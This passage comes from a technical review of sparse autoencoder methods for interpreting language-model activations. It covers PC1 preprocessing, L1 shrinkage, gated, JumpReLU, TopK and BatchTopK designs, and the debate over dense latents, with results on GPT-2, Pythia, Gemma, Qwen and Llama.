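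The method of ranking latents also matters. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's nonzero activations with nonzero values it had taken elsewhere, rather than with zero, the sharing rate of GPT-2's top 50 was 83% even with PC1 left in. The same test on Pythia-1.4B gave only 27.5%. With zero ablation, ignoring the first token when computing the ranking raised GPT-2's rate to 70%. The GPT-2 result therefore depends heavily on one token position and on the use of zero ablation, while the Pythia-1.4B result is more robust.

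The Gemma-2 models do not show the effect, and the final layer of a model may not either. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for 11% of the variance and the top 50 have a sharing rate of 96% without correction. Another limitation is the small training set of five million tokens, which meant that training went over each vector about 16 times. The texts were Wikipedia paragraphs of at most 128 tokens. Texts this short raise PC1's share, so the effect could be weaker in SAEs trained on long documents.

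### The effect of an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the activations, favours the single latent in the example, because it builds PC1 with a total activation of a, while the pair needs 2a. More generally, no combination of unit-length directions can build a vector of length a with a total activation below a, and only the direction of the vector itself reaches that minimum.

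Delisle and Tan tested this by adding an L1 term with a coefficient of 0.3 to the TopK loss on GPT-2. The sharing rate of the top 50 latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5 and the error outside PC1 stayed at 13.9%. But the penalty did not replace the tiles with a single latent. The number of latents partly aligned with PC1 grew from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE, and they still filled 73% of the top 50. Most of them recurred, so the penalty seems to do more to make the combination repeatable than to make it simple. The same coefficient left almost no latents active in another set of GPT-2 runs, which clipped large gradients.

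A comparison of five sparsity objectives supports the same conclusion. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit as an average over a batch, JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, and a gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. The figures are sharing rates for the top 50 latents, chosen from the 1,500 with the largest activations, so the TopK column differs slightly from the one in the previous table.

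| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 33.0% | 32.0% | 47.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 62.0% | 61.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 86.0% | 98.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.0% | 18.0% | 26.0% | 15.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 9.0% | 9.5% | 14.5% | 87.0% | 96.5% |
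| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 63.0% | 95.0% |

Only the ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty have high sharing rates in every model. The gated results are erratic, and one of the Qwen runs failed. The usual gated penalty applies to whether a feature activates and leaves part of the activation's size unpenalised. When Delisle and Tan also penalised the size on GPT-2, sharing rose from 11% to 98%. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't show that L1 is the best choice overall, because the comparison covers reproducibility and sparsity but not reconstruction quality.

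### Scaling, centring and leaving tokens out

The mildest preprocessing divides all activations at a layer by one fixed number. Lieberum and colleagues did this for Gemma Scope so that the same training settings would work across layers. This scales every variance by the same factor, so PC1's share of the total doesn't change. Delisle and Tan found the same limitation in crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that reconstruct two sets of activations with one set of latents. Top-50 sharing stayed at 2–3% when they gave each set its own scale, but rose to 83–93% when they removed PC1.

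Subtracting the mean activation addresses a different problem, a large offset shared by every token. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent whose initial encoder weight on that dimension is +0.01 gets a constant input of +10 and is always active, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and is never active. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) measures the offset as γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where μ is the mean activation and σ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. On AlphaFold3, a protein model with a high γ, subtracting the mean cut dead latents at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. It made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, which have a low γ. Centring is still worth doing, since one can build it into the SAE's initial bias without adding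 computation. But it doesn't solve the PC1 problem, which Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs had even with the mean subtracted.

For their GPT-2 SAEs, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI normalised each token's activation vector by subtracting its own average across coordinates and dividing it by its length, so every token counts about equally in the loss. In the normalised space, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside the first principal component is only 1.03 times the total FVU, but converting the same reconstructions back to the original scale raises the ratio to 10.9. Normalisation is not a substitute for subtracting the mean activation. On the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that normalisation left about 20% of latents dead, while subtracting the mean left almost none.

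Leaving out the first token also cuts PC1's share, from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share only falls from 99.9% to 99.7%, because other tokens have massive activations too. Pythia-1.4B barely improves, from 96% to 92%. Even in Llama, the method works only when the text begins with the usual start marker. Without it, dropping the first token still leaves PC1 with 91%.

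Filtering by activation norm catches extreme tokens wherever they occur. In April 2026, Alibaba Cloud released Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Its developers excluded activations with extreme norms from training but did not report the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm, and each removed about 0.8% of tokens in early and middle layers. On the remaining tokens, the total FVU and the FVU outside PC1 were nearly equal. On the full set, some of these SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than predicting the mean would. Anyone splicing such an SAE into the model should probably leave the extreme tokens unchanged.

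### Whitening and removing PC1

Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance:

z = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ (x − μ)

The columns of E are the principal components, and the diagonal matrix D holds their variances. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on whitened activations from middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. With whitening, the accuracy of single-latent classifiers rose from about 76% to 81% for ReLU and from 75% to 81% for TopK. Explained variance fell by about four percentage points in both cases.

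Their largest reported gain, 372%, was for ReLU SAEs on a test of whether removing a few latents affects one class and leaves the others alone. Whitening raised the ReLU score from 0.021 to 0.098, still below the 0.141 that TopK SAEs scored without it. Whitening did not significantly improve the TopK score. A test on removing spurious correlations gave a similar result. Whitening seems to help ReLU SAEs narrow the gap with TopK SAEs on these two tests, while the gain in classification is more general. Whitening also gives weight to directions that may hold only noise, which Sarawatula and Klindt suggest as a reason for the worse reconstruction.

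Removing PC1 is a more targeted change. Delisle and Tan subtract the mean, remove the PC1 component, and train the SAE on what is left:

input = (x − μ) − [v · (x − μ)] v

After decoding, the original PC1 component and the mean are added back because the language model depends on them. Replacing the PC1 component with its average in Qwen-2.5-7B raised the loss from 2.6 to 8.4.

The next table compares methods by FVU outside PC1, measured on all tokens after undoing the preprocessing. The method in the last row uses 63 active latents plus the PC1 value, to match the standard SAE's 64.

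| Preprocessing | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted (standard) | 0.137 | 0.221 | 0.323 | 0.198 |
| Per-token centring and normalisation | 0.138 | 0.222 | 0.474 | 0.195 |
| Extreme norms filtered out in training | 76.9 | 1.85 | 253 | 24.3 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 0.218 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
| PC1 removed, then added back | 0.134 | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.195 |

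The methods that keep every token perform about equally well on models other than Qwen. On Qwen, whitening and removing PC1 are both much better than the standard SAE, though whitening raises the total error to 2.4 times the standard value. The standard Qwen SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents on PC1 for any token with a very long activation vector, leaving almost none for the rest of the activation. Removing PC1 also reduced the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE's reconstruction by 44% on Qwen, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, but by only 1–11% on the other models tested.

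The main benefit elsewhere is a more reliable ranking of latents. In the models where important latents had been the least reproducible, the sharing rate of the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The rate for the whole dictionary hardly changed in most models, so removing PC1 does not solve the wider problem of SAEs differing between seeds. Automated interpretability scores for the top 100 latents rose on GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models but fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy on four text classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point on average.

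For an existing SAE, there is a fix that doesn't require retraining. Delisle and Tan excluded from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed 1–4% of active latents. The new top 50 had sharing rates of 77.5–96%. They also tried using five latents from each list to change whether a model preferred "is" or "are". Latents from the original top 50 never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Those from the filtered list succeeded 9%, 32% and 4% of the time respectively, so they were more useful but still usually failed.

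### Released SAEs

Delisle and Tan then checked SAEs that other groups had released, using short WikiText passages for all but the Pythia SAE. The ratio in the table is the FVU outside PC1 divided by the total FVU, so a ratio of 1 means that including PC1 does not change the FVU.

| SAEs | Number tested | Range of ratios | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 6 | 1.02–1.06 | 1.02 |
| OpenAI GPT-2, normalised activations | 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
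| Gemma Scope | 24 | 1.04–1.56 | 1.05 |
| Pythia-160M, 2,049-token texts | 1 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 12 | 1.35–2.20 | 2.10 |
| Qwen-Scope, extreme norms removed | 6 | 1.03–1.09 | 1.03 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 6 | 4–220 | 98.8 |

Most of these SAEs are much less affected than the ones Delisle and Tan trained, largely because their developers normalised activations or left out special tokens. SAEs trained on the middle layers of the Gemma models are an exception. At layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, a Gemma Scope SAE has an overall FVU of 18% but leaves 28% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

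Ratios of this size can change how SAEs compare. A Gemma Scope 2 SAE for layer 13 of Gemma-3-1B has an FVU of 12%, while a Gemma Scope SAE of the same width for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has an FVU of 21%. Outside PC1, their FVUs are 27% and 26%, respectively.

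## Sparsity from penalties and gates

The oldest way to make an SAE sparse is an L1 penalty on its activations. In Delisle and Tan's tests, this penalty made important latents far more likely to recur across seeds. But it makes every activation too small, a bias called shrinkage. Gated SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this bias by computing separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. JumpReLU SAEs also learn more latents that are active on a large share of tokens, and it is unclear whether suppressing those latents loses information.

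### Shrinkage

Suppose an activation vector contains exactly a units of one latent's decoder direction, which has length 1. If the latent's activation is z, the squared error is (a − z)² and the L1 penalty is λz, so training minimises

(a − z)² + λz

The derivative is −2(a − z) + λ. Setting it to zero gives

z = a − λ/2

or z = 0 if a is below λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.4, the best activation is 0.8. Its loss is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36, while perfect reconstruction would cost 0.4. Longer training cannot fix this, because the loss itself favours the wrong answer.

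The penalty subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak ones lose the largest share of their value. With λ = 0.4, a true value of 3 becomes 2.8, and a true value of 0.3 becomes 0.1. Lowering λ reduces this shrinkage but lets more latents become active.

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues' 2024 paper, measures shrinkage with a number γ. Dividing an SAE's reconstructions by γ gives the lowest squared error that any rescaling can achieve. An unbiased SAE has γ = 1, and the example above has γ = 0.8. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and mostly live latents had γ between 0.77 and 0.88. Shrinkage was milder at layer 4 of Pythia-2.8B, where γ was 0.97 to 0.98.

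An SAE can lower its L1 penalty without becoming sparser by lengthening its decoder directions. Researchers usually prevent this by holding every direction at length 1. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues rescaled the directions after each update and removed the part of the gradient that would have changed their length.

The alternative is to put the length into the penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe a version that comes from Anthropic:

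S(f) = f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …

Here fᵢ is the activation of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. An activation of 0.1 on a direction of length 10 now incurs the same penalty as an activation of 1 on a direction of length 1, so lengthening a direction and scaling down its activation to match no longer reduces the penalty. Neither remedy eliminates shrinkage.

### Gated SAEs

The encoder of a ReLU SAE has two jobs. It picks the active latents, which requires some pressure towards sparsity, and it estimates their sizes, where that pressure only does harm. A gated SAE has a separate path for each job:

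gate = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

size = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

A latent's activation is its magnitude if its gate value is above zero, and zero otherwise. Separate encoder matrices for the gate and the magnitude would increase the number of parameters by half, so each row of W_mag is instead the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number. This adds only two parameters per latent.

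Training the gate is awkward because its output is a yes or no. A small change in W_gate usually changes no decision, so the reconstruction error gives it no gradient. An L1 penalty on the positive gate values does give a gradient, but on its own it would simply push every gate shut. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss, which asks the gate values to reconstruct x by themselves:

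loss = ‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ‖ReLU(gate)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(gate))‖²

The last term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the auxiliary task trains the gate without changing the decoder directions. In the one-latent example, the penalty again shrinks the gate value to 0.8. This does no harm because the decoder receives the size path's output, which is not penalized and can reach 1.

Ablations on GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, supported most of these choices. Letting the auxiliary loss update the decoder made results worse. Giving the two paths entirely separate matrices did not help and may have hurt slightly.

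### How much gating helps

Running the decoder twice makes each training step take about 50% more compute, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs that had 50% more latents. The next table pairs SAEs with similar L0 from their residual stream results. Splice cost is the rise in the language model's loss, in nats per token. A latent counts as live if it was active at least once in the last million tokens.

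| Model and layer | ReLU + L1: L0 | Splice cost | Live latents | Gated: L0 | Splice cost | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, 4 | 15.9 | 0.21 | 96% | 16.2 | 0.13 | 99% |
| Pythia-2.8B, 12 | 52.1 | 0.32 | 67% | 52.8 | 0.16 | 83% |
| Pythia-2.8B, 16 | 42.7 | 0.43 | 68% | 37.5 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Pythia-2.8B, 20 | 13.6 | 1.17 | 60% | 15.4 | 0.71 | 59% |
| Pythia-2.8B, 28 | 42.9 | 0.97 | 23% | 46.6 | 0.63 | 41% |
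| Gemma-7B, 6 | 18.1 | 0.64 | 17% | 14.3 | 0.09 | 99% |
| Gemma-7B, 13 | 14.3 | 0.90 | 98% | 13.1 | 0.21 | 99% |
| Gemma-7B, 20 | 16.0 | 0.94 | 99% | 15.6 | 0.39 | 98% |
| Gemma-7B, 27 | 27.6 | 5.25 | 2% | 25.9 | 1.46 | 32% |

Gated SAEs do better in every row, but some rows are poor tests of gating. At layer 27 of Gemma-7B, 98% of the ReLU SAE's latents were dead, so the comparison is with a failed training run. In the three more informative rows, where nearly all latents were live in both SAEs, gating reduced the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE by 38% on Pythia and by 77% and 58% on Gemma. Even these gains may be partly due to tuning, since the ReLU SAEs for the two larger models used a different learning rate that the researchers did not optimise further.

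The differences are smaller at the other sites. On GELU-1L's MLP neurons, gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss at each L0. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, gating reduced the loss added by splicing in the SAE from 0.025 to 0.018 on MLP outputs, at an L0 of about 24, and from 0.0065 to 0.0040 on attention outputs, where both SAEs had an L0 of 18.7. The paper's main text reports an improvement at every site, but an appendix notes one exception among the MLP and residual stream sites. This is probably the MLP output at layer 27 of Gemma-7B, where the ReLU SAE added 1.17 to the loss and the gated one added 1.38 at an L0 of about 20.

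The better reconstructions did not make residual stream latents easier to interpret. Raters blind to the SAE type scored each latent's interpretability as 0, 1 or 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average across all sites (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), mostly because of a 0.40 difference on MLP outputs. On the residual stream, the difference was −0.07 (interval −0.28 to 0.12).

Correcting shrinkage explains only a small part of the gated SAE's gain over the ReLU SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained ReLU SAE on GELU-1L, froze its directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap. They also kept the trained decoders and replaced the encoders with a slower search for the best few latents. The best gated decoder was then only marginally better than the best ReLU one, which suggests that much of the benefit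 comes from an encoder that picks latents more accurately.

### JumpReLU and the L0 penalty

Because its two paths share their directions, a gated SAE is equivalent to an SAE with one encoder and a different activation function, called JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Each latent has its own learned positive threshold θ. In the toy SAE from the first section, the bias of −0.2 that set latent 5 to zero also lowered latents 3 and 4 by 0.2. With no bias and a threshold of 0.2, latent 5 is still zero, but latents 3 and 4 keep their full values of 1.2 and 2.2. The squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.01.

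Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on L0, the number of active latents, instead of L1:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

With an L0 penalty, any activation of the single latent above zero adds λ to the loss, whatever its size. If the latent is active, its best value is therefore a, which gives no error and a total loss of λ. If it is inactive, the loss is a². The best activation is therefore a when a² > λ and zero otherwise. With a = 1 and λ = 0.4, the best activation is 1, compared with 0.8 under the L1 penalty.

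The two versions of λ are on different scales, so the next table uses values that give both penalties the same cut-off of 0.2.

| True value a | Activation with L1, λ = 0.4 | Activation with L0, λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3 |

When the penalty counts active latents, the length of the decoder directions also does not affect it, since rescaling a latent does not change the count. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the directions at length 1 in their main experiments, but later found that dropping this constraint did not change the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

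### Training a threshold that has no gradient

An L0 penalty is hard to train with because the loss changes in jumps as a latent's threshold θ changes. If the latent's encoder value on some token is 0.5 and θ is 0.2, raising θ to 0.201 does not change the loss on that token. The gradient with respect to θ is therefore zero for almost every token.

The average loss over all tokens does change smoothly, however. Raising θ slightly silences the latent on the few tokens whose encoder values lie just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the slope of this average:

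slope = (E[I | z = θ] − λ) × p(θ)

where I = 2θ d · (x − x̂)

The density p(θ) measures how often encoder values fall close to the threshold. The quantity I measures how much the reconstruction error on those tokens would increase without the latent, and λ is the reduction in the sparsity penalty from having one fewer active latent. The threshold rises if λ is larger than I and falls if it is smaller.

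In the one-latent example, I equals θ² for a token exactly at the threshold, because the derivation treats a latent there as half active, which makes x − x̂ half of θd. The slope is then proportional to θ² − λ, so the threshold stops moving at √λ. This matches the earlier rule that a latent should be active when a² > λ.

To estimate the slope from a batch, training counts only the tokens whose encoder value falls in a narrow window around the threshold, and averages I − λ over the batch:

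slope ≈ (1/Nε) × sum of (I − λ) over tokens with |z − θ| < ε/2

N is the batch size and ε, the bandwidth, is the width of the window. With a threshold of 0.2 and a bandwidth of 0.01, only tokens with encoder values between 0.195 and 0.205 contribute to the estimate. A very narrow window makes the estimate noisy because it contains few tokens, while a wide one biases it by including tokens far from the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a bandwidth of 0.001 after scaling activations to a mean squared length of 1. Window shapes other than a rectangle worked about as well.

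In code, this is a straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the real step function, but the backward pass replaces its derivative with an artificial one that is nonzero only inside the window. The L0 penalty affects only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights are trained only to reconstruct the activations.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. They tested the residual stream after layers 9, 20 and 31. At the same L0, replacing the original activations with JumpReLU reconstructions increased the language model's loss less than using gated SAE reconstructions. JumpReLU SAEs matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs on this measure, but whether the small margin is reliable depends on how noisy the measure is. Five human raters found latents from all three designs about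 equally interpretable. The published results cover only Gemma 2 9B, though the researchers report similar preliminary results on Pythia.

### Aiming for a chosen L0

With a linear penalty, L0 depends on λ in a way that is hard to predict, so researchers often train several SAEs to get the sparsity they want. *Jumping Ahead* also describes a penalty that aims for a target, L\*:

λ(L0/L\* − 1)²

In tests at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way ended close to their targets and reconstructed activations about as well as those trained with the linear penalty. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used a version with a different scale:

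λ(2/L\*)(L0 − L\*)²

Unlike the linear penalty, this one also discourages an SAE from using too few latents. Since the formula applies to each token separately, it discourages variation in the number of active latents between tokens. If the target is 100, a token with 50 active latents and a token with 150 each incur a penalty of 50λ, even though their average is on target.

Anyone reimplementing the formula should check its scale, because the printed factor of 2/L\* may be a mistake. McDougall and colleagues chose it so that the gradient would roughly match the linear penalty's gradient, λ, when L0 is twice the target L\*. But the derivative of the printed formula is 4λ(L0 − L\*)/L\*, which equals 4λ at that point. A factor of 1/(2L\*) would give the intended match.

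### Penalising latents that are active too often

In the Gemma 2 9B comparison, both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. These dense latents made up at most 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 80 latents. Even so few can affect L0, since 50 latents each active on 20% of tokens add 10 to it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the dense latents tended to be less interpretable than other latents.

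An L0 penalty does nothing in particular to prevent them. Average L0 is the sum of every latent's frequency, so one latent active on half of all tokens costs the same as 50 latents active on 1% each. In a 2025 collection of research notes from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. If pᵢ is the frequency of latent i, the new penalty can be written as

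λ × sum of pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

where p₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With p₀ = 10%, the 50 rare latents together cost 0.55λ and the single dense one costs 3λ. Penalising only the squares would be simpler, but it would charge very rare latents almost nothing and so squeeze all frequencies towards the middle.

Smith and colleagues tested the penalty at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It removed most of the dense latents. Reconstruction was slightly worse at the same L0 but still compared well with TopK and gated SAEs. The penalty tended to improve an average automated interpretability score that gave more weight to latents that fire often, but gated SAEs scored best when L0 was low.

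*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a section of the researchers' notes, describes a penalty on dense latents, which are those that activate often. The researchers were not sure that this was progress, partly because the penalty might just split each dense latent into several less frequent ones that are no easier to understand. A reader raised a similar objection in a discussion of the section. Dense latents might be the axes of a subspace that the language model really does use all the time, so breaking them up would take the SAE further from the model's own features. The researchers replied that something like this was plausible, and that they had shared the method as a proof of concept.

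In a later major release, McDougall and colleagues combined the quadratic L0 penalty with a second penalty on high-frequency latents. Across 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, no residual stream latent was active on more than 10% of tokens. They do not report how much the second penalty reduced reconstruction quality.

### The case for keeping dense latents

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues against frequency penalties. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who led the work on the frequency penalty, is a co-author.

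Their main experiment tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training. They trained a TopK SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then set that part of every activation to zero and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as usual. The result was the same for dictionaries of about 16,000 and 33,000 latents.

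Something in a small subspace of the residual stream causes dense latents. Each dense latent is not necessarily a feature, though, because an SAE would also assign latents to a high-variance direction that the language model never uses.

Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner whose encoder and decoder directions are nearly opposite to their own. This suggests that many of these latents represent one sign of a quantity that can be positive or negative. An SAE's activations cannot be negative, so it needs a separate latent for each sign. If the quantity is rarely close to zero, one of the two latents is active on nearly every token.

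Sun and colleagues then looked for the roles of individual latents in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Of the dense latents at layer 25, 20% (21 latents) raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another 40% point largely into a subspace that has little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing some of these directions changed the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's predictions far more than removing random latents did. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the scaling factor in the model's final normalisation, so these directions seem to control the model's confidence.

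In middle layers, some pairs seem to change meaning from one text to the next. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. In one test, the model's activations were pushed towards one latent of a pair, and another language model judged which latent's examples the new text resembled. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the judge was unsure in at most 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. These latents might represent whatever topic is current, or some general property that is hard to describe.

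The evidence is strongest for position, next letters and confidence, because latents for these can be compared with a measurable quantity. But Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their study of roles also covers only one model, with one SAE per layer. Even if a dense subspace is real, its individual latents may not be meaningful, because many sets of axes reconstruct it equally well. A workshop abstract, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that changing the SAE's seed changes the individual latents but not the subspace.

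### What would settle the question

Reconstruction error at a fixed L0 reveals little about what a frequency penalty removes, because a small rise in total error could be spread evenly over all directions or concentrated in the few that carry position or confidence. A better test would be to train pairs of SAEs with and without the penalty, at the same width and L0, and measure the error inside the subspace spanned by the unpenalised SAE's dense latents. It would also help to check whether simple classifiers can still read position from the reconstruction, and whether splicing the reconstruction into the model changes the entropy of its predictions. None of the work on the penalty reports these measurements.

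If the error in the subspace rises and position or confidence becomes harder to recover, the penalty has made the SAE lose information. If neither happens, the information is still there, but spread over less frequent latents. That is an improvement only if a person can understand those latents, and for some properties it probably is not. For example, nouns make up well over a tenth of English text, so an SAE with a strict 10% limit on how often a latent can fire cannot have a single latent for "this word is a noun". It has to divide nouns into narrower groups, whether or not the language model does.

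Sun and colleagues suggest a third option, giving dense subspaces a separate part of the SAE outside the sparse dictionary. Removing the first principal component before training and adding it back afterwards already does this for one direction. The absence of dense latents in Gemma Scope 2 results from how the SAEs were trained, and until someone runs such tests, it is weak evidence about whether Gemma 3 has dense features.

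## Sparsity from keeping only the largest latents

An SAE can keep a fixed number of its largest latents and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising active latents. TopK does this for each token, and BatchTopK does it across a whole batch. Both let researchers choose L0 directly, but if L0 is too low, the latents mix several features. How an SAE scores its latents also matters, because tokens with long activation vectors can produce high scores regardless of their content.

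### TopK

Gao and colleagues applied TopK, a design from 2013, to language models:

f(x) = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here b is the decoder bias, and TopK keeps the k largest entries. The loss has no sparsity penalty, so nothing in it shrinks the activations. To test for shrinkage, the researchers froze the choice of active latents in trained SAEs and searched for the activation values that gave the lowest error. In ReLU SAEs, these values were higher on average than the encoder's, but in TopK SAEs they were not. Using the best values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so avoiding shrinkage explains only part of TopK's advantage.

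The main comparison used layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. With about 33,000 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty at the same L0, and about as well as gated SAEs. With about 131,000 latents, its reconstructions also raised the language model's loss less than those of any other design. The ReLU SAEs were a fair baseline because the researchers tuned the learning rate and penalty, and few latents were dead. On GPT-4 activations, TopK raised the loss less than other designs with the same squared error, but the researchers trusted these runs less than those on GPT-2.

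A TopK SAE works best near the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, the error first fell a little and then grew much larger. Adding a second loss term, computed with four times as many latents kept and given one eighth of the weight, fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy at the original k.

### BatchTopK

TopK uses exactly k latents on every token, however simple or complicated the token is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this rule by keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so the number of latents can vary from token to token.

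Suppose k = 2 and a batch has two tokens, each with three latents. Suppose also that the decoder directions are at right angles and the values before selection are exactly right. The table shows the errors under these assumptions.

| Method | Token with 5, 4, 3 | Token with 2, 1, 0.5 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | keeps 5, 4 | keeps 2, 1 | 3² + 0.5² = 9.25 |
| BatchTopK | keeps 5, 4, 3 | keeps 2 | 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 |

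Both methods use four activations, but BatchTopK places them where they reduce the error most. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), TopK acts like a sparsity penalty with a separate λ for each token, while BatchTopK acts like one with the same λ for the whole batch.

The drawback is that a token's active latents depend on the rest of the batch. If the second token shared a batch with one whose values were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it would keep both 2 and 1. To avoid this after training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the selection with a fixed threshold:

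θ = average over batches of the smallest activation kept

If the smallest activation kept is 2 in one batch and 1.6 in another, θ is 1.8. The second token then always keeps only its activation of 2. A trained BatchTopK SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also selects activations across the batch in training and applies a fixed threshold afterwards.

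Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B over a billion tokens. They measured reconstruction error and how much the model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. With an average of 32 active latents per token, BatchTopK did better than TopK on both measures in both models. It also beat JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2. On Gemma, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every k tested (16, 32 and 64), but a smaller loss increase only at 16. BatchTopK used only one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. It used very few on tokens marking the start of a text.

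### What goes wrong when L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some values of L0 are wrong, because an SAE with too few active latents gets a lower error by learning mixtures of features. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

Suppose features f₁ and f₂ have directions at right angles and size 1 when present. On 40% of tokens f₁ occurs alone, on another 40% both occur, and on the remaining 20% neither occurs. The SAE can use only one latent per token.

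| Direction of the active latent | Error on f₁ alone | Error on both | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.83f₁ + 0.55f₂ | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Training favors the mixed direction. An SAE with two latents could reach zero error by using one for f₁ and the other for f₁ + f₂, but then no latent would represent f₂ on its own.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for TopK SAEs that have no biases and share weights between encoder and decoder. If some tokens contain more than k features, small changes that mix features reduce the error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary. The proof requires only that features occur together, not that they be correlated, but uncorrelated features did not mix in their experiments. The decoder bias may explain the difference, since it can supply the average amount of a missing feature.

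The experiments used artificial activations with known features. In one, five features were each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. The researchers started a BatchTopK SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Four of the latents picked up part of the fifth feature. The sign was positive if the fifth feature tended to occur with the latent's own feature and negative if it tended not to.

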